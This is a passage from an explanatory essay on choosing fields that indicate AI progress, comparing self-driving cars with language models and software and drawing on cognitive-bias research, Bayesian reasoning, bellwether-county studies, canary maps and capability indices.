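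Driving may have diverged from other AI fields for several reasons. A driving mistake can kill someone, so a car has to be far more reliable than a chatbot before a company can release it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that safety requirements slow down learning, because a company can't let an unsafe car practise on public roads the way DeepMind's AlphaZero practised chess against itself. Patel points out that each new robotaxi requires a new car, while one more conversation with a language model costs little. He also suggests that a car's software can't use a very large model because it has to react quickly. Language models could also learn from an enormous supply of text, while there are few examples of rare events on the road. Nobody has measured how much each of these factors contributed.

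On the other reading, driving was a good guide to how long it takes to turn a demonstration into a dependable service. Karpathy said he had a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014 and thought the technology was very close. He explains the delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine, one that works 99% of the time has its second, and each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. If he is right, a demonstration that works nine times out of ten is only a fifth of the way to a system that fails once in 100,000 attempts. Karpathy thought his team at Tesla had gained two or three nines in five years. His rule is a rough impression from one project, and it gives no estimate of how long a nine should take in another field.

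Karpathy expects serious software to face the same problem, because a mistake there can leak the personal data of millions of people. Patel objected that much of the time spent on driving went into basic perception and common sense, which large models now have, so moving these models to a new field might be more like taking a working robotaxi to a new city. He added that copying software is much cheaper than building cars. Karpathy accepted the second point, saying that "bits are a million times easier" than anything in the physical world. He was less sure about the first, since language models still make many mistakes.

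Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument under the name "capability-reliability gap". They write that self-driving cars needed more than two decades for a cycle of improvement that AlphaZero completed in hours, and they expect progress to be slow in other uses where errors have serious consequences. One of their examples is a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One reason was that its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is known too late to be useful.

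Proponents of the second reading do not claim that every field behaves like driving. They accept that language models have made translation software much easier to build, a kind of progress that driving did not indicate. So even on this reading, driving is not a good measure of what AI can do. At best, it is a guide to uses in which mistakes have serious consequences and developers can't practise safely.

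The evidence is mixed even within that group. Waymo took about six years from Karpathy's perfect ride to open a driverless service to the public, and about ten to reach 50,000 paid rides a week. OpenAI went from GPT-3 to ChatGPT in about two and a half years, but a chatbot can be useful while making many mistakes. Coding agents are a better test because their mistakes can do serious damage. Karpathy said in October 2025 that the leading ones had not existed a year earlier, and he expected huge demand for them. Programmers adopted them much faster than cities got robotaxis, but programmers can check code before using it, which passengers can't do with a car's driving decisions.

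## How to choose a field that indicates AI progress

After 2018, language software improved quickly while self-driving cars improved slowly, but people choosing which field to watch in 2018 didn't know that would happen. They were likely to trust the first example that came to mind, or to trust a case because of its past record. Psychologists and political scientists had long studied both mistakes.

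### Easy to recall, easy to mistake

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes availability, a rule of thumb in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but fame also makes examples easier to recall. In one experiment, people listened to a list of well-known men and women and then said whether it had contained more men or more women. The men were more famous in some lists, and the women were in others. Each time, the listeners wrongly thought that the more famous sex had more names.

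Tversky and Kahneman thought that salience had the same effect. Seeing a house on fire probably raises someone's estimate of the risk more than reading about a fire does, and people who pass an overturned car temporarily think accidents are more likely. They offered both examples as common experience, without an experiment, but the idea fits driving well. Someone who wondered in 2018 how AI was doing would have remembered the crash in Tempe more easily than a gradual improvement in photo search.

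Tversky and Kahneman called another rule of thumb representativeness: people judge how likely a thing is to belong to a class, or to come from a certain cause, by how much it resembles what they expect of that class or cause. The name is confusing here, because an indicator field is representative if its progress tracks progress in other fields, regardless of what it resembles. A car that sees, decides and moves looks much more like an intelligent machine than a translation website does, but that resemblance is not evidence of whether the two will improve in the same years.

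People who judge by resemblance also tend to ignore how likely something was to begin with. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people read short personality sketches and estimated the chance that each person was an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some participants knew that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others knew that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Both sets of participants gave essentially the same answers. When a sketch was written to give no clue about the person's profession, people estimated 50% whatever the proportions. Without any sketch, they used the proportions correctly.

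### How much a delay should have changed anyone's mind

If deep learning were stalling, we would expect self-driving cars to be late. Someone who judges by resemblance will consider only this. A better estimate also accounts for how likely a stall seemed before the news of the delays, and how likely the delays would have been without a stall.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that someone in 2018 saw a 30% chance that deep learning was stalling. If it was, they thought self-driving cars were 95% likely to be late, and if it was not, 70% likely. Of 1,000 such situations, 300 would involve a stall, and the cars would be late in 285 of them. The other 700 would involve no stall, and the cars would be late in 490 of those. So the cars would be late in 775 situations altogether, and 285 of these would involve a stall. In the form of Bayes' rule, with S for a stall and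 D for a delay:

P(S | D) = (0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70) = 0.285 / 0.775 ≈ 0.37

The delay should have raised the probability of a stall only from 30% to about 37%. The result depends heavily on how likely a delay was without a stall:

| Chance of a delay without a stall | Chance of a stall after a delay | Chance of a stall if the cars had come on time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 3% |
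| 50% | 45% | 4% |
| 70% | 37% | 7% |
| 90% | 31% | 18% |

If delays had been rare even when progress was good, this delay would have been strong evidence of a stall. But if delays were normal, an on-time launch would have been much more informative than a delay. In the 70% row, an on-time launch would have cut the probability of a stall from 30% to 7%, while the delay barely changed it.

There were good reasons to think delays were normal. Tversky and Kahneman noted that a new product usually depends on a series of steps, and that people overestimate the chance that all of them will succeed. A robotaxi service in 2019 needed working perception and prediction, current maps, a validated car, permission to operate and an affordable cost. If there were seven such steps, each independently 90% likely to be ready, the service would have had only a 48% chance of launching on time, even if deep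 learning was progressing well. The machine learning researchers whom Katja Grace's team surveyed in 2016 had also expected driverless trucks in 2027, years after the dates executives gave for robotaxis.

Repeated delays are weaker evidence of a stall than they seem. If each missed date were independent and equally strong evidence, ten of them would raise the probability of a stall from 30% to about 90%. But the companies shared methods and problems and had watched one another's announcements, so their misses had common causes, and the tenth added little to the first. Tversky and Kahneman found that redundant evidence makes people more confident, although predictions are more accurate when their inputs are independent.

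### Counties that picked the winner

Another way to choose an indicator field is to pick one that has kept pace with AI as a whole so far. American political reporters have long chosen counties to watch in this way. In *Data mining coincidences*, Tufte (2008) recalls a test that he and his student Richard Sun published in 1975. They found no bellwether districts, "at least not if they are chosen before the fact." A county's perfect record did not help predict its vote in the next election. Tufte adds the example of Ferry County in Washington state, which had voted for every winner since 1960 and drew reporters in 2008, but voted that year for John McCain, who lost.

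Luck alone can explain such streaks. Grofman and Chen, in *Bellwether counties are mostly a matter of chance*, imagined that every county voted by tossing a coin. With about 3,600 counties, they would expect 28 to match the national winner seven times in a row. (The true number of counties is nearer 3,100, which gives 24.) If one miss is allowed, the number rises to nearly 200. Anyone who searches enough counties will find a few with impressive records, but most of those records will not hold up in later elections.

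Gimpel, Reeves and Trende (2022), in *Reconsidering Bellwether Locations in U.S. Presidential Elections*, repeated the test with another 50 years of results. They used the three definitions that Tufte and Sun had set out:

| Kind of bellwether | What the county has done | How well this predicts the next election |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Voted for the winner every time | After ten correct votes, about 3 points more likely than other counties to pick the next winner |
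| Barometric | Finished within 2.5 points of the national result | Counties that did so in 2012 and 2016 had a 47% chance of doing so in 2020, against 2% for the rest |
| Swingometric | Shifted between elections by within 2.5 points of the national shift | No relationship |

A county that follows the national swing is the closest counterpart to a representative field, because both are about change. Yet the records of such counties predicted nothing. Gimpel and colleagues also found that over 62% of counties matched the national swing in 2020, when it was only about two points. When the swing is that small, nearly any county seems to follow it, so a match is little evidence that the county will follow the nation in a landslide.

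Gimpel and colleagues found that bellwether counties were on average 95% white, compared with 86% for other counties, and also poorer and less educated, so they were not the small copies of the country that reporters had hoped for. Barometric counties, whose results stay close to the national vote, do have some predictive value, so a county's record is not always worthless. Tufte and Sun had found a weaker version of this effect. Of 35 counties that stayed close to the national vote from 1936 to 1964, 14 were within 2.5 points of it again in 1968.

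AI fields are harder to test as indicators than counties are, because there are only a few dozen of them and there is no equivalent of the national vote to check them against. They also tend to attract attention after a run of good results. As Tversky and Kahneman explained in their account of regression to the mean, an unusually good performance partly reflects luck, so the next one is usually worse. Driving became famous after ten years in which cars went from breaking down in the desert to crossing cities, so people should have expected slower progress afterwards even if nothing had changed in AI.

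Tufte and Sun preferred other forecasting methods partly because nobody knew what made a county follow the nation. Researchers choosing a field to indicate AI progress can at least ask why progress in that field should lead to progress in others.

### Cremer and Whittlestone's map

Cremer and Whittlestone asked this question in 2020, building on Etzioni's idea of canaries, and developed their answer in *Artificial Canaries* (2021). They first choose the event they want to be warned about, because a canary for human-level AI may be useless as a canary for the automation of half of all jobs. Then they collect the milestones on the way to that event and work out which depend on which. The canaries are the milestones that many others depend on.

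Cremer and Whittlestone tried this method on AI that performs as well as an average adult on the mental abilities that economically useful work requires. For the milestones, they used interviews with 25 experts, 14 from machine learning or computer science and the others from fields such as psychology, neuroscience, philosophy and mathematics. Nobody has expertise in the path to human-level AI, so instead of asking for milestones directly, the interviewers asked about limits that the experts knew from their own work, such as what deep learning would never be able to do. Cremer and Whittlestone turned each limit into a milestone and ended up with 34, including causal reasoning, common sense, grammar and learning from small amounts of data.

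They then drew a graph with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would make progress on the second more likely. One chain runs from handling abstract concepts to reasoning about things that nobody can observe, and then to reasoning about causes. The milestones with the most outgoing arrows were symbol-like representations, in which a network breaks down what it sees into separate, reusable parts, and flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and update it later. The 2021 version adds the ability to posit unobservable things, such as another person's intentions. It also counts a bottleneck, a single milestone that blocks the way to an important one, as a canary.

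Driving is not among the 34 milestones. The nearest is the ability to navigate "brittle environments", which are irregular and give little quick feedback about success. But driving gives a lot of quick feedback, as Jeff Schneider pointed out to Brooks's readers. Even if driving did fit this milestone, it would come after a canary, because the milestone depends on flexible memory in the graph.

This is weaker evidence against driving than it looks, because Cremer and Whittlestone asked about the limits of a method, so the experts named abilities rather than products. In principle their approach allows applications as canaries, and they suggest text summarisation as one. Driving would be an obvious candidate if the event in question were mass unemployment among lorry drivers.

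Cremer and Whittlestone drew the graph themselves, without the experts, and call it one of many possible maps. Several of the 34 milestones may be the same thing under different names, because they kept each expert's wording. A larger and more varied group would know more but might never agree on one graph. The two warn that machine learning researchers may overrate their own topics, while people from other disciplines may not understand what current systems can do. The graph also has no dates, so a canary might be reached only shortly before the event it is meant to warn of. A good map of what AI still lacks might also speed up AI development. They still think a rough map is better than each scholar's private guess, and they would accept some false alarms to avoid missing a real warning.

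It has since become clearer that outsiders may also be unable to observe a canary. Grammar and mathematical reasoning were both supposed to depend on symbol-like representations. Language models now write grammatical prose, and at least one has reportedly outscored every human entrant in a university mathematics contest. Either the networks acquired such representations without anyone announcing it, or they didn't need them and the supposed dependence was wrong. Outsiders could hardly have told which, since the representations would be inside the network and Cremer and Whittlestone had left the design of tests to later work. Few other advances depended on self-driving cars, though everyone could see them. Symbol-like representations may support many advances, but they can't serve as a warning if nobody can detect them.

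### Surveys, indices and task horizons

Forecasters can watch many fields instead of looking for one good one. Surveys such as the one by Grace's team cover dozens of tasks, so a single slow or fast field can't dominate the picture. In an example from Tversky and Kahneman, an urn contains balls of two colours, two-thirds one colour and one-third the other. One person draws five balls, and four are red. Another draws twenty, and twelve are red. The odds that the urn is mostly red are 8 to 1 after the first draw and 16 to 1 after the second, though most people think the first draw is better evidence. A mixed record from many fields can likewise be better evidence than a striking record from one.

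These surveys are weak because they rely on expert forecasts, which Cremer and Whittlestone doubt. The questions are often ambiguous, and the experts have no training in quantitative forecasting. The answers also don't show why the experts disagree or what would change their minds.

A combined index instead merges models' scores on many tests. One example is the Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research institute. By Epoch's figures, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A new model can't do well on such an index merely by excelling at one famous test. But the tests are tasks that a model can do on a computer, so the index doesn't reflect whether robotaxis succeed or fail. Although the index is a good guide to average performance on the tests it includes, a single number hides uneven progress, such as the split that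 opened between driving and language.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The unit is meaningful outside the laboratory, and *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes the measure as a way round the problem of models quickly reaching the top score on ordinary tests. But it has a ceiling too. In May 2026 METR wrote in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks are also mostly software work, which raises the question of whether software now has the role that driving had in 2018.

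### Whether software is the new driving

Software is salient to the people who write most about AI. Programmers use coding agents every day, and the companies that build AI are full of programmers. The agents' successes and failures are less obvious to everyone else, because passers-by can't watch them work. The wider public is more likely to notice chatbots. So software probably has a smaller audience than driving had, but one with more influence over forecasts and investment.

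The argument for watching software is better than the argument for watching driving ever was. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Seventeen of them described much the same path, in which AI first speeds up programmers, then takes over parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole research projects by itself. One researcher thought that a model very good at coding would already be almost very good at machine learning research. If that is right, progress in software would lead to progress in many other fields, because better programs would help to build better AI of every kind. Better self-driving cars would not have this effect.

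The interviews can't show that the path is real. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. They had found some by searching for papers on self-improving AI and others through personal contacts and recommendations, so people who already took the idea seriously were probably overrepresented. Eleven worked or had worked at the leading AI companies, where people code for a living, and Cremer and Whittlestone had warned about experts who overrate their own area. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

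Software also has advantages that other fields lack. A computer can check much code immediately by running it, failed attempts usually do little harm, and AI developers are themselves heavy users of coding tools. Rapid progress in software is therefore likely even if progress elsewhere is slow, so it may be a weak sign of progress in robotics or medicine. Delays in driving were a similarly weak sign of a stall in AI, because they were likely even in good years for the field. The record so far supports this doubt. AI could write simple programs sooner than the researchers in Grace's survey had forecast, while robots fell behind the forecasts for folding laundry and assembling Lego. Judging robots by coding assistants would have led to too much optimism, much as judging language models by cars led to too much pessimism.

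What the public sees of AI's programming ability may also lag behind its real state just when progress matters most. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected AI companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, mainly because a release would help competitors and the companies would want the computing power for their own research. Only a fifth expected a public release. Others pointed out that companies need revenue and so have to sell what they build.

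Software is a reasonable field to watch for signs that AI research itself is speeding up. As a measure of AI in general, it has the same defect as driving, but it errs in the opposite direction.

### A checklist, with driving in 2018 as the example

Each question below has an answer that someone could have worked out from public information in 2018.

| Question | Driving in 2018 |
|---|---|
| What exactly is the field supposed to indicate? | Unclear. It stood for the health of deep learning, for AI in general, or for a taxi business, depending on the writer. |
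| Would anyone have chosen it if it were less famous? | Probably not. It had visible cars, promised dates and crashes. |
| Does its progress have the same causes as progress elsewhere? | Partly. Perception relied on deep learning, but the cars also needed maps, hand-written rules and very high reliability. |
| Has its progress kept pace with other fields so far? | No. Photo search and reading house numbers had already become useful products. |
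| Do other advances depend on it? | Few. |
| How likely is the same news if AI is doing well? | Very likely for a missed date, much less so for an on-time launch. |
| Can outsiders measure it? | Better than most fields, because of California's reports, but companies counted their own disengagements. |
| Does it move early enough to warn anyone? | No. The demand for safety made it late. |

Driving does well only on measurement, which is one reason people kept using it. Whether the same news would have come even if AI were progressing well is the hardest question to answer honestly after the fact, because by then a delay looks either inevitable or damning. It is better to write down beforehand how likely a delay would be if AI were progressing well and how likely if it were not. Someone who in November 2017 had put a 70% chance on GM missing its date even if deep learning was progressing well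 would have had little reason to think worse of AI when Cruise gave up the date in July 2019.
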